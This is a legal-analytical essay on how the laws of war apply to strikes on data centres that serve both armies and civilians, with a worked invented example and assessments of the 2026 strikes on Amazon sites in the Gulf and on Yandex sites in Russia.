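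Suppose all the army's drone video reaches the invented data centre and its sister site through one military relay mast in a field, and the army needs 48 hours to replace the mast. Destroying the mast stops all the analysis for those 48 hours. Destroying the data centre stops all of it for 6 hours and half of it after that, so over the same 48 hours the army loses the equivalent of 27 hours of analysis (6 + 42 ÷ 2). Destroying the data centre disrupts more analysis than destroying the mast only if the operation lasts longer than 90 hours, when the loss passes 48 hours (6 + 84 ÷ 2).

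An attacker planning a three-day assault would therefore have to choose the mast. In a month-long campaign, the army would lose 48 hours if the mast were hit and 363 if the building were. Those advantages are not similar, so Article 57(3) might not rule out attacking the building. But the attacker should also consider hitting the mast again each time the army replaces it. With eight strikes, the army would lose 384 hours and the hospitals' servers would keep running.

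### A cyber operation or a smaller strike

Just Security's analysis of the Amazon strikes suggests two alternatives to destroying a shared data centre. A cyber operation might cut the army off from its data or disable particular servers. A limited strike might hit only the area that holds the military servers. On the ICRC's view, an attacker must use one of these methods if it is feasible and would gain the advantage the attacker wants with less damage to the building's civilian part. On the American and Israeli view, damage to the target's own civilian part does not count in this choice either, so the attacker need not choose a narrower method just to save a bank's servers.

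But the two views will often lead to the same choice, because both require the attacker to minimise deaths and injuries. The invented data centre always has at least 15 people inside, and four hospitals use it. Both views would require the attacker to use a cyber operation that stopped the army's work without starting a fire, if it was feasible and achieved about as much.

Several things can make it infeasible or less useful:

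- **No access.** The attacker may have no way into the network, and finding one can take months.
- **A short effect.** Engineers may restore the army's servers within a day, while a burnt building stays shut for 30.
- **Spread.** Malicious software may reach the hospitals' servers as well, and then it may not be the safer method.
- **Doubt about the result.** The attacker may be unable to tell whether the army's system has really stopped.

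How much the software's short effect matters depends on the operation. If the attacker's troops need six hours to cross a river, software that disables the army's servers for a day is as useful as a missile, because either way the sister site takes over half the work after six hours. An attacker may also be reluctant to reveal a secret way into the network that it hopes to use later. This is a valid military consideration, but if it were always decisive, an army with cyber weapons would never be obliged to use them.

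The main obstacle to a limited strike is fire, which may spread from the army's servers to everyone else's. A supporting system may be a better target than the servers themselves. If Hall 3 had its own cooling plant outside the building, destroying the plant would force the operator to shut down the hall's 10,000 servers but leave the other 30,000 running. The 8,000 civilian servers in Hall 3 would stop too, but most would probably survive.

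The attacker would need to know which hall the army rents, whether a hospital rents servers there too, and whether it has a weapon accurate enough to hit the cooling plant. An attacker without such a weapon does not break the law by not using one, but it must judge the attack by the harm the weapon it has is likely to cause.

### Timing and warning

Attacking the invented data centre at night spares most of the staff and changes little else:

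| Expected result | By day | At night |
|---|---|---|
| People in the building | 120 | 15 |
| Deaths among them | 72 | 9 |
| Deaths among hospital patients | 2.4 | 2.4 |
| Civilian servers destroyed | 38,000 | 38,000 |
| Military analysis lost | 363 hours | 363 hours |

The attacker must wait until night if it can do so without losing much, but it could not be expected to wait if the video was guiding an artillery attack at noon. Patients make up about a fifth of the expected deaths at night (2.4 of 11.4), compared with about 3% by day, so it matters more at night whether the hospitals can switch to their backups. Switching may be harder then, because fewer technicians are on duty. More people are also in nearby homes at night, where smoke could reach them while they sleep.

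Article 57(2)(c) requires "effective advance warning" of attacks that may affect civilians, unless circumstances do not permit it. Attackers commonly object that a warning gives up surprise. This objection is strong when the target is a missile launcher that can drive away. It is weaker for a data centre, which cannot move, although its operators can transfer the computing work to another site.

In the invented example, an hour's warning would let the army start moving its work an hour earlier. The complete stoppage after the strike would last five hours instead of six, but the total loss would fall only from 363 hours to 362.5. By giving up that half hour of disruption, the attacker could save most of the 9 staff it expected to kill and give the hospitals time to change to paper records. The warning would put the attacker at a greater disadvantage if the army could use the hour to bring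 in air defences, which seriously threaten slow drones. The attacker could then reasonably give a less specific warning, or none if a warning would probably make the attack fail.

A warning must be useful in practice to the people at risk. Israel gave an hour's notice before it destroyed the Al-Jalaa Tower, which let the occupants leave. Iran's Tasnim news agency published a list of about 30 American technology sites but gave no times, so staff could have acted on it only by staying away indefinitely. A warning does not turn a civilian site into a military objective, and technicians who stay behind remain civilians.

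The attacker must also cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not a military objective or that the harm would be excessive. An aircraft's crew can do this by turning back. A drone flying to preset coordinates without a radio link cannot receive new orders, so whoever launches it must make the last checks before launch, and the facts can change during a long flight.

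### The defender's duties under Article 58

Article 58 requires the parties to a conflict, "to the maximum extent feasible", to try to move civilians and civilian objects under their control away from military objectives, to avoid placing military objectives in or near densely populated areas, and to take other necessary precautions. Diakonia, a Swedish aid organisation with a legal programme on armed conflict, summarises this as a responsibility to separate civilians and civilian objects from military objectives as much as possible.

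The part about densely populated areas has limited effect on data centres. Moffet and Travers note that most are already in less populated industrial zones because of their size and their need for power and water. An army can rent servers in a building with few neighbours and still endanger patients in a city an hour away. Any duty to separate military from civilian computing must therefore come mainly from the other two parts of the article.

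The article also does not make clear who must act when one state's army rents servers in another state. The host state controls the land, the army decides where to put its work, and a company runs the building. UNIDIR leaves open whether feasible precautions include strict physical separation and which of the three would have to provide it. It seems reasonable to expect each to do what only it can do. For example, the army can choose a site without hospitals, and the host state can set conditions for foreign military customers.

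### Decisions made in peacetime

A data centre cannot be moved once an attack is under way. Klonowska and Schmitt (2026) argue in *Data Centers at War* that peacetime decisions about where to put data centres and how to protect them may determine the risks civilians face when a war begins.

Gabija Grigaitė makes a related argument on the ICRC's law and policy blog about a brigade-level training area that Lithuania plans at Kapčiamiestis, near its borders with Poland and Belarus. The armed forces chose the site from seven they assessed, and reportedly found 12 residential buildings and one commercial building inside it. But the explanatory note to the draft law omitted how many people lived around the site and how close it was to critical civilian infrastructure. Planners would make the same mistake with a data centre if they counted its staff and ignored the hospitals that depend on it.

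A state at peace could object that Article 58 does not yet bind it, because the article addresses "the Parties to the conflict". Grigaitė relies on the preventive purpose of the principle of precaution, and she acknowledges that the law sets no fixed distance between military objectives and civilians. The objection has some force as a reading of the text, but if the duty began only when fighting started, a state could keep its targeting software in the same building as its hospitals' records for ten years and then truthfully say that separating them was no longer feasible.

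### The case for separate buildings

Moffet and Travers want states to keep military computing physically apart from civilian data centres. They argue that a state may not put a munitions factory in a residential area and should meet the same standard with its servers. SMEX calls for a "clear firewall" between military and civilian uses, backed by government regulation and the operators' own policies. Buzatu warns that sharing makes civilian infrastructure a more plausible target and the harm from an attack harder to contain.

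Separation by software is not enough against a missile. Access controls and virtual machines can keep an army's files away from a bank's, but both still sit on hardware in the same building. Just Security describes three stronger measures:

| Measure | Existing example | Result in the invented data centre | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| The army does not use data centres that serve civilians | South Korea's Defense Integrated Data Center | The army leaves and the building becomes civilian | The army may lose access to the best chips |
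| The army uses a private provider but has separate buildings | Amazon's modular data centres for the US Department of Defense | The 2,000 servers move to a building of their own | The provider must build and run a separate site |
| The army shares only with less critical tenants | None given | The hospitals and banks leave and the shops stay | Somebody has to know what every tenant does |

South Korea's centre shows the value and the limits of the first measure. According to Just Security, North Korean cyber operations against it in 2017 did not affect civilian data or services. But we can infer little from them about how such a site would survive a missile.

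Armies have several objections to moving out, the first being that they would lose capability. Israel argues that large technology companies give it storage and advanced chips that it could not get from state-owned data centres alone. This is a better argument against the first measure than the second, because a provider can put the same chips in a separate building if the army pays for one.

Separation also reduces resilience. In a large commercial cloud, an army can borrow spare servers when it loses its own. Suppose the invented army instead spreads its 2,000 servers over four small buildings. To keep working at full capacity after losing any one building, it needs about 667 servers in each, or 2,668 in all, a third more than before. The extra servers are expensive, but armies routinely pay for spare vehicles and ammunition.

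The most awkward objection is that a building used only by the army is an easier target. The attacker no longer has to worry about hospitals, and an intelligence officer who finds the site can be confident about its use. But Article 58 does not require an army to label its buildings, and the army may hide them, bury them or surround them with air defences. By moving out, the army mainly loses the protection it got from the presence of civilians. A commander might understandably want that protection, but it puts the civilians in danger.

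*When the Cloud Becomes a Target* (Amoah, Bazilian and Matisek, 2026) recommends spreading data centres geographically and treating them as critical infrastructure. Dispersal helps civilians if it gives banks and hospitals copies of their data in more places. It can harm them if an army spreads its computing across twenty commercial buildings, because each may then become a military objective. An army can disperse without endangering civilians only if it uses buildings they do not depend on.

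Article 58 does not ban sharing outright, because it requires precautions only "to the maximum extent feasible". Just Security explains that feasibility includes the success of military operations. A small state whose own data centres have been bombed may have no alternative to a commercial cloud. A rich state that had years to prepare and rented shared servers because they were slightly cheaper would find it much harder to rely on the qualifier. Even while sharing, it could probably have kept its targeting software separate from hospital systems, which costs far less than a new building.

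### Backups, bunkers and air defences

Helping hospitals and utilities keep working without a data centre is often the cheapest precaution. If better backups cut the chance that each hospital in the invented example loses its systems from one in five to one in twenty, expected patient deaths fall from 2.4 to 0.6 (4 × 0.05 × 3). The backups should not be kept at the sister site, since the army plans to use that building too and the attacker may strike both. Good backups also reduce the harm an attacker must expect, which can make a strike on the building easier to justify, although the patients are still safer.

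Governments can also protect the buildings. Cawley (2026), in *Russia wants to camouflage its data centers to stop them being bombed*, reports that Russia might even move its data centres underground. A bunker protects the servers whatever their legal status. Camouflage is also lawful, but it doesn't show a careful attacker that a site is civilian, and an attacker who discovers it may wonder what the owner is hiding.

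Russia is pressing private owners to do more. On 24 August 2026 President Putin decreed that the state may temporarily take control of critical facilities if their owners fail to protect them from Ukrainian drones or rebuild them after attacks. According to Associated Press' *Putin decree lets Russia take control of infrastructure* (2026), the decree applies to communications facilities, among others, but the report does not mention data centres. Deputy Prime Minister Denis Manturov said the decree did not mean nationalisation and would not be widely used. Analysts told the agency that the Kremlin wanted companies to pay for their own defences and for repairs to refineries that drones had hit several times.

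Temporary state management does not make a civilian building a military objective, because status under Article 52 does not depend on ownership or control. Weapons on the premises are a greater danger to the building's civilian status. In May Russian lawmakers let the Central Bank, Sberbank and other financial institutions install air defences on their sites. A gun that only shoots down drones aimed at a civilian bank arguably contributes nothing to military action, since it prevents an unlawful attack. If it also covers a nearby arms factory, it plainly does contribute. On the majority view of what counts as one object, a gun built into the roof could then expose the whole building to attack. Putting the guns some distance away would give Russia's civilian data centres better legal protection.

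### When the defender fails

An army that puts its servers among hospitals without good reason may violate Article 58, but the attacker must still verify the target, weigh the harm and take precautions. Article 57 contains no exception for a careless or unlawful enemy. Article 51(8) expressly provides that an enemy's use of civilians as shields does not release the attacker from its duties towards them. The same reasoning applies to violations of Article 58, because the patients did not choose where the army put its servers, and the army's fault does not reduce the harm to them.

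The British military manual accepts that the attacker's duties continue, but lets those judging proportionality take the enemy's unlawful conduct into account. This is meant to stop an army from benefiting from its own violation. But in the invented data centre example, it could mean giving less weight to a patient's life because of a lease the patient had never heard of. It is fairer to count the harm in full and hold the defending commanders responsible for their part in it.

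Even if a defending army expects the enemy to bomb civilians anyway, it must still keep its own servers away from them where it can.

### What companies can know and disclose

Articles 57 and 58 impose duties on the warring parties, not on technology companies, but companies hold much of the information that both sides need. A cloud provider usually knows who its direct customers are and which region they pay for. It may know much less about what they compute, especially if they encrypt their data. Some building owners rent out only floor space, power and network connections, an arrangement that SMEX says is common in the Gulf. Such an owner has even less information, and may know that a cloud company rents a hall without knowing that an army rents servers from that company.

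*In the Line of Fire* (2026), by Hickey, Glick and two other lawyers at the firm Mayer Brown, advises companies to consider tagging military workloads or sending them to separate infrastructure. The lawyers admit that many companies cannot yet do this, for example when a government buys the same product as everyone else. Tagging would at least let a provider keep a known military workload out of a building that serves hospitals. It would also create a record of where military workloads run, which an enemy would want to steal.

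The same lawyers suggest telling potential adversaries that a site is civilian and what harm an attack on it would do. An attacker that receives credible information has to consider it, and could no longer claim not to know about the hospitals. But an enemy may not believe a company that sells to the other side's army. And if a provider vouches for nine of its ten sites, everyone will infer that the tenth has a military use. Civilians at the nine sites would benefit from the announcement, but the army would probably forbid it in its contract with the provider.

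More modestly, a provider could privately tell hospitals and utilities that they may be sharing a building with a military customer, without naming the customer, so that they can move their data or keep copies elsewhere. Companies owe their own technicians a similar warning. Hickey and colleagues also advise companies to ask whether government customers will compensate them for harm from the government's use of the service, though they say such promises are available only in narrow circumstances. If armies had to pay for the risk they bring to a building, they might find renting space in a commercial data centre less attractive.

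Microsoft's decision in 2025 to cut off Israel's Unit 8200 shows that a provider can act against one customer without affecting the rest. The Israeli military had stored intelligence on Microsoft's servers in the Netherlands and had reportedly used them to run an OpenAI language model, according to Just Security. Cutting off access ends a possible military use of a data centre without risk to its other customers. It doesn't necessarily reduce the overall danger to civilians, because the customer may move its work to another company, and Israel also relied on Amazon's cloud.

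### Military computing in a country outside the war

The Dutch servers raise a further problem, because data centres can serve an army from a country that is not fighting. The law of neutrality governs relations between warring states and those that stay out of the war. Its main treaty for land warfare, Hague Convention V of 1907, makes neutral territory inviolable. In return, a neutral state must not let a warring state move troops or convoys of munitions across its land, or set up a wireless station there to communicate with its forces. But it need not stop warring states from using telephone and telegraph networks, including private ones, as long as any restrictions apply to both sides equally.

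Cloud computing fits neither rule exactly. A server hall that an army builds abroad to run its targeting system is much like the forbidden wireless station. An army that rents ordinary cloud servers on the same terms as any other customer can reasonably argue that it is using something like a public telephone network. That argument weakens if the servers analyse drone video and pick out targets, since a telephone line only carries messages. No treaty settles the matter. *Tallinn Manual 2.0* concludes that a neutral state may not knowingly allow a warring party to conduct hostile operations from digital infrastructure on its territory, but a government may not know what an encrypted workload is doing.

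Even a clear violation of neutrality does not by itself make it lawful to attack the building. The injured side must normally ask the neutral state to end the military use and give it reasonable time to do so. According to the Tallinn experts, the injured side may act itself only if the violation is serious and the neutral state fails to stop it. They say it may skip the request only if the threat is immediate and no other timely remedy exists.

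A missile strike on a neutral country must also be lawful under the UN Charter, which allows force on another state's territory only with that state's consent, with the Security Council's authorisation or in self-defence against an armed attack. Hosting servers is very unlikely to count as an armed attack by the host. In Nicaragua v. United States (1986), the International Court of Justice held that even supplying rebels with weapons was not an armed attack. An attacker could argue instead that it was defending itself against the army that rented the servers, and that the host was unwilling or unable to stop that army. Some states, including the United States, accept this argument and others reject it. The rules on military objectives, proportionality and precautions would also apply to the strike.

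Iran's attacks on the Gulf states raise different legal questions depending on the target. Just Security notes that Iran's strikes on American bases there might have raised the question of when a state may attack an enemy on neutral territory. The Amazon data centres were not on those bases, and Iran's bombardment had in any case brought the UAE and Bahrain into the war.

In the Dutch case, traditional neutrality law would not clearly apply to Israel's fight against Hamas, because it covers wars between states, but it could apply to a war between Israel and Iran. If Unit 8200 had still been using the Dutch servers in 2026, Iran would have had to show, before attacking them, that they were supporting operations against it. Unless the danger was immediate, it would also have had to ask the Netherlands to end that use first. A missile strike would have been an attack on a member of NATO. UNIDIR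 warns that strikes on data centres far from the fighting could widen a war in this way.

Russia has even less of a case for attacking servers that hold Ukrainian government data in allied European countries. Keeping a copy of a land registry abroad is not a hostile operation from neutral territory. Some of Ukraine's allies also supply it with weapons. The older law of neutrality forbids neutral states to do this, though the United States has long held that they may favour the victim of an unlawful attack. On either view, sending weapons does not make a supplier's data centres military objectives. To attack one lawfully, Russia would still need evidence that the particular building was contributing to Ukraine's military action, and a ground under the UN Charter for using force against the country where it stands.

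## Judging an attack afterwards

An investigator at a burnt data centre can often learn more about the damage than the attacker knew beforehand, but much less about why the attacker chose the building. Outsiders often lack the most important evidence because armies keep their intelligence secret and cloud companies seldom disclose who rents their servers.

### The reasonable commander

Courts ask what a reasonable commander would have concluded from the information available before the attack. An early version of this test comes from the trial of Lothar Rendulic, a German general who devastated northern Norway in 1944 because he expected Soviet forces to pursue him. They did not pursue him, but an American tribunal at Nuremberg acquitted him on that charge in 1948 because he could honestly have thought the destruction necessary on the facts as they appeared to him.

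In its 2003 trial judgment against the Bosnian Serb commander Stanislav Galić, the Yugoslavia tribunal required an attacker's belief to be reasonable as well as honest. It held that nobody may attack an object unless it is reasonable to believe, in the attacker's circumstances and with the attacker's information, that the object contributes to military action. For proportionality, it asked what "a reasonably well-informed person in the circumstances of the actual perpetrator", making reasonable use of the information, could have expected. Leaving a recent satellite photograph unopened therefore does not excuse a commander. Klonowska and Schmitt cite the 2006 appeal judgment, which raised Galić's sentence from 20 years to life, on attacks made without sufficient certainty.

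The results of a strike can provide only weak evidence of what the attacker intended. At the trial of the Croatian general Ante Gotovina, the judges treated shells that landed more than 200 metres from a military objective as a sign that his artillery had aimed at civilians. The appeal judges rejected that figure in 2012 because nothing in the evidence supported it, and acquitted him.

Secrecy makes attacks on data centres harder to judge than attacks on artillery, because the wreckage does not show who was renting the servers. Even official investigators may get little help. When the committee that reviewed NATO's 1999 bombing of Yugoslavia asked about specific incidents, NATO replied in general terms. A journalist who finds no evidence of military use can report only that nobody has published any, which does not prove that the data centre had no military use.

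A provisional judgment may also have to change when the attacker gives a reason for the attack. In his July primer in Just Security, Schmitt writes that the first reports of the Wildberries strikes made a violation, and possibly war crimes, seem plausible. President Zelensky's claim about drone parts then complicated the assessment.

### A breach, a crime or a lawful tragedy

Public argument often runs together three different findings:

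| Finding | Who is responsible | What an investigator must establish | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breach of the laws of war | A state | Its forces broke a rule, whether or not anyone had criminal intent | Planners bomb a bank's data centre because they trusted an old file that they could easily have checked |
| War crime | A person | A serious breach, committed with the intent or knowledge that the crime requires | An officer knows that the centre serves only banks and orders the strike anyway |
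| Tragic but lawful result | Nobody | The attacker followed the rules, and the harm was unforeseeable or not excessive | A hospital moves its systems into an army's data centre the night before a carefully planned strike, and patients die |

Civilian deaths therefore do not prove that an attack was unlawful, and even an unlawful attack may not be a crime. A state may owe compensation for a breach even if no court could convict any of its officers. The Eritrea-Ethiopia Claims Commission, for example, decided what the two governments owed each other without trying any pilots.

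### The crimes in the Rome Statute

The Rome Statute of 1998 created the International Criminal Court (ICC) and defines the crimes it can try. Two of them fit strikes on data centres:

- **Attacking civilian objects.** The accused directed an attack at a civilian object and intended that object to be the target.
- **Causing clearly excessive harm.** The accused launched an attack knowing that it would cause incidental harm "clearly excessive" in relation to the "concrete and direct overall military advantage anticipated".

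For both crimes, the prosecution must also show a link to an international armed conflict and that the accused knew the facts that made it one. The statute's words "clearly" and "overall" do not appear in Additional Protocol I, so an attack can violate the proportionality rule without being a crime under the statute. Under the court's Elements of Crimes, a document that guides its judges, the accused must also have personally judged the harm to be clearly excessive. This is hard to prove against an officer who never thought about the hospitals. Failing to take precautions is not a separate crime in the statute, though it may help to show what the attacker intended.

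The statute also leaves open whether data counts as an "object". The Lieber Institute's *Accountability for Cyber War Crimes* (2024) points out that the statute refers to attacks on "objects" without defining the word, although Russian hackers have used more than 15 types of data-destroying software during the war in Ukraine. This matters less in a case about a drone strike on a building.

An honest mistake of fact is a defence if it removes the required intent or knowledge. An officer who believed that a bank's data centre ran a targeting system did not intend to attack a civilian object, even if the belief was careless, though the officer's country may still have broken its duty to verify the target. A mistake about the law is usually no defence. An officer makes this kind of mistake by attacking an American company's site, knowing it does no military work, in the belief that American ownership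 makes it a target.

An officer who suspects that a target is civilian and attacks anyway might be guilty before one court and not another. The Yugoslavia tribunal accepted recklessness as sufficient in the Galić case, and Human Rights Watch also defines war crimes as serious violations committed "deliberately or recklessly". But the Rome Statute generally requires intent and knowledge, which ICC judges have read as excluding recklessness.

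Before an attack, soldiers must presume that a doubtful object is civilian, but the prosecution cannot rely on that presumption at trial. It must prove beyond reasonable doubt that the object was civilian, so a doubt that should have stopped an officer from attacking may later lead to an acquittal.

### Which courts could hear a case

The ICC can normally try crimes committed on a member state's territory or by a member state's nationals. A non-member state can also accept the court's jurisdiction for particular events, and the UN Security Council can refer a situation to the court. These rules lead to very different results for the strikes of 2026.

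Russian strikes on Ukrainian data centres fall within the court's jurisdiction because they took place in Ukraine, which joined the court in 2025 and had accepted its jurisdiction earlier. In a close precedent, ICC judges issued arrest warrants in 2024 for senior Russian officers and a former defence minister over missile strikes on Ukraine's electricity infrastructure, according to an Associated Press story in the Star Tribune. The warrants alleged both of the crimes described above. The judges reasoned that even if some of the installations were military objectives, the expected civilian harm was clearly excessive. But a warrant requires only reasonable grounds to believe that the suspect committed a crime, a much lower standard than a conviction requires.

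The ICC probably could not hear a case about Yandex, because Russia is not a member and Ukraine joined with a declaration that excludes war crimes by its own nationals for seven years. The court also could not normally hear a case about the Amazon sites, because Iran, the UAE and Bahrain signed the statute but did not ratify it. The UAE or Bahrain could still accept the court's jurisdiction over the strikes on its territory.

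National courts can also try war crimes. Meduza reports that Ukrainian prosecutors have opened war crimes cases under Article 438 of the country's criminal code over Russian attacks on the delivery company Nova Poshta. They could use the same article for attacks on data centres. Some other countries let their courts try foreigners for war crimes committed abroad, but usually only if the suspect is present. A court in a country at war may also find it hard to judge either side's officers impartially.

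### The Gulf strikes of March 2026

The six questions from the first section produce these answers for the Amazon data centres:

1. **The target.** Drones hit two AWS buildings in the UAE directly, and each needs its own assessment. If Iran had aimed the drone that landed near the Bahrain site at something else, the damage to the data centre would be incidental harm. The coordinates programmed into the drone would settle the matter.
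2. **Contribution to military action.** No public evidence places military work in these buildings. The best argument for it, which draws on facts in Just Security's March analysis, is indirect. American forces reportedly kept using Anthropic's Claude Code during the war, Amazon is its main cloud provider, and armies want computing close to the fighting to reduce delays. But none of this identifies a building. A record of a military workload running in one of them on 1 March would change the answer for that building.
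3. **Military advantage.** If American or other forces were relying on a building for operations in the region, Klonowska and Schmitt think destroying it clearly offered a definite advantage. If no army was using it or about to, there was none. An investigator would need to know how much military work stopped and how much Iran could have expected to stop.
4. **Certainty.** Iran's public explanations conflict over whether it already knew what the centres did. Reliable intelligence from before 1 March could support a reasonable belief, even if it later proved wrong.
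5. **Incidental harm.** The main accounts describe failed banking and payment services but no deaths at the sites. Hospital records might reveal harm to patients. Even then, nobody could say whether the expected harm was excessive without knowing what military advantage Iran expected.
6. **Precautions.** Tasnim's public list of American technology sites came ten days after the first strikes, so it did not warn anyone about them. Evidence of an earlier warning would help Iran, while evidence that it had access to AWS's network would raise the question of why it used drones.

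The public record supports a provisional finding that Iran broke the laws of war by striking the data centres in the UAE, mainly because state television said Iran struck them to find out what they did for the enemy. That is not a lawful ground for an attack. The finding is provisional because a television report is not an order, and the officers who planned the strikes may have had better evidence.

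A war crime is much harder to establish. An officer who thought the centres might be military and struck without finding out was reckless. Recklessness could be enough under Human Rights Watch's definition, but probably not under the Rome Statute. Proof that he knew the buildings had no military use would change the answer under the Statute.

### The Yandex strikes of October 2026

Ukraine's strikes on three Yandex data centres lead to a similar result, but for different reasons:

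1. **The target.** Each of the three sites is a separate object. Meduza's *Ukraine hit a data center operated by the Russian tech giant Yandex* places the Sasovo centre in part of the "former" Sasta machine-tool factory, whereas Antoniuk described a plant under British sanctions. An investigator should find out whether the plant was still making anything for the army, and whether it shared a building with the servers.
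2. **Contribution to military action.** No published evidence ties the servers to Russia's armed forces. DIESL's *Data centre warfare* (2026), an analysis by a research group at Aalto University, found that only about 5% of the Russian public-sector domains in its sample appeared to depend directly on Yandex. This is weak evidence against military use, because it measured email and content delivery and not rented computing. A Defence Ministry lease would change the answer, as would proof that one of the supercomputers was training a military model.
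3. **Military advantage.** Zelensky described one benefit the day after the third strike. According to Allnutt (2026), in *Zelenskyy Says Yandex Strikes Crippled Pro-Kremlin Bots But Tech Experts Question Evidence*, he told a conference in Warsaw that there were fewer hostile bots on social media. Automated traffic from Yandex's network had fallen to about 0.4% of its recent peak, but researchers said most of the drop came from the programs that index websites for its search engine. Even a real fall in propaganda would be a political or psychological gain. Evidence that a Russian unit lost computing power it needed would be much more relevant.
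4. **Certainty.** When Zelensky said "We hit back", he added, "I can't give you all the details," as Meduza reported. Ukraine may therefore have had intelligence that it has not published. The target files would show whether it did.
5. **Incidental harm.** No injuries were reported at Sasovo or among Yandex's employees at Kaluga. Outages reached glucose monitors, according to DIESL, and taxi and delivery apps failed in several neighbouring countries. A diabetic who comes to harm because a monitor stops working is a casualty, and medical records could show whether this happened. By the third strike, Ukraine's planners had also seen the outages from the first two, so they could foresee more.
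6. **Precautions.** The first strike came at night, when fewer employees were probably at work. If Ukraine did have a military target inside one of the sites, an investigator would ask whether it could have hit that part alone.

On the public record, the Yandex sites were civilian objects and the strikes on them breached the laws of war. This finding is less secure than the one against Iran, because an army that wants to retaliate may still choose a lawful target, and Ukraine's secret files could show that it did. But Ukraine has offered no evidence that the sites were military.

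The public record doesn't support a finding that any Ukrainian officer committed a war crime. A planning document that described the sites as purely civilian would be strong evidence of a war crime. A credible intelligence report of military use at the sites would be a defence, even if the report was wrong.

### The published verdicts

Moffet and Travers judge the Amazon strikes most harshly, calling them "likely war crimes" because there was no public sign that the centres were in military use or about to be. This is a good argument that Iran committed a breach, but they do not examine what Iranian commanders knew or intended. They also classify the crime as attacking a civilian population, although attacking civilian objects fits a data centre better. They say there is too little information to decide whether the strikes on Tehran's data centres were war crimes. They date those strikes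 to 5 March, which would place them after the first Amazon strikes.

Klonowska and Schmitt are more cautious in their March analysis. They conclude that the Amazon strikes were unlawful if the centres were not in military use and were not almost certain to be, but that the public facts do not allow a definitive judgment. Their caution is right on the centres' status and on proportionality, but it matters less if Iran struck to find out what the centres did, because that would be unlawful whether or not they were in military use.

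Human Rights Watch assessed a wider set of attacks and did not mention data centres. It found that Iran had unlawfully targeted civilian objects in the Gulf, such as financial centres, in a campaign that had killed at least 11 civilians by 16 March. It was more cautious about three airports because it could not confirm whether they had military uses. It also quoted a Revolutionary Guard general who said Iran "will hit all economic centers in the region". A prosecutor could use that threat as evidence of a policy, but would still have to connect it to the officers who chose the Amazon sites.

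SMEX takes the broadest position, that data centres should not be lawful targets. This is a reasonable proposal for governments, given how many civilian services depend on data centres, but it goes too far as a description of current law, because a data centre that runs an army's targeting software can meet both conditions of Article 52. SMEX partly concedes this when it urges governments and companies to take precautions so that data centres do not "become lawful targets". It also accepts that the balance between civilian damage and military advantage may change.

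Milanovic and Schmitt examined the Russian and Ukrainian justifications in October. According to ANNA News, a partisan Russian outlet, they concluded that Ukraine's strikes may violate the laws of war because Ukraine has not shown that the sites had military uses. The outlet dropped this uncertainty in its headline and stated that Ukraine is violating the law. An attacker has no general duty to publish its evidence, so Ukraine's silence does not prove a breach, but it leaves outsiders with little reason to accept that the sites were military.

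### What evidence to look for

Investigators should ask for digital evidence quickly, because companies delete old logs and fire may have destroyed the only local copy. The most useful items are:

- **Tenant records:** leases, subleases and billing data that place a customer in a particular building on the day of the strike.
- **Network logs:** traffic between the site and military users, with an expert to interpret it, since many people misread the fall in Yandex's automated traffic.
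- **Target files:** the intelligence, its date, the checks that officers made and the legal advice they received.
- **Strike statements:** every reason the attacker gave, in the original language and with the time, so that later justifications are easy to spot.
- **Weapon evidence:** wreckage, flight data and programmed coordinates, which help to separate an intended hit from a miss.
- **Repair and backup data:** what stopped, for how long, and where the military and civilian work resumed.
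- **Medical and emergency records:** deaths, injuries and delayed treatment that doctors can link to the outage.
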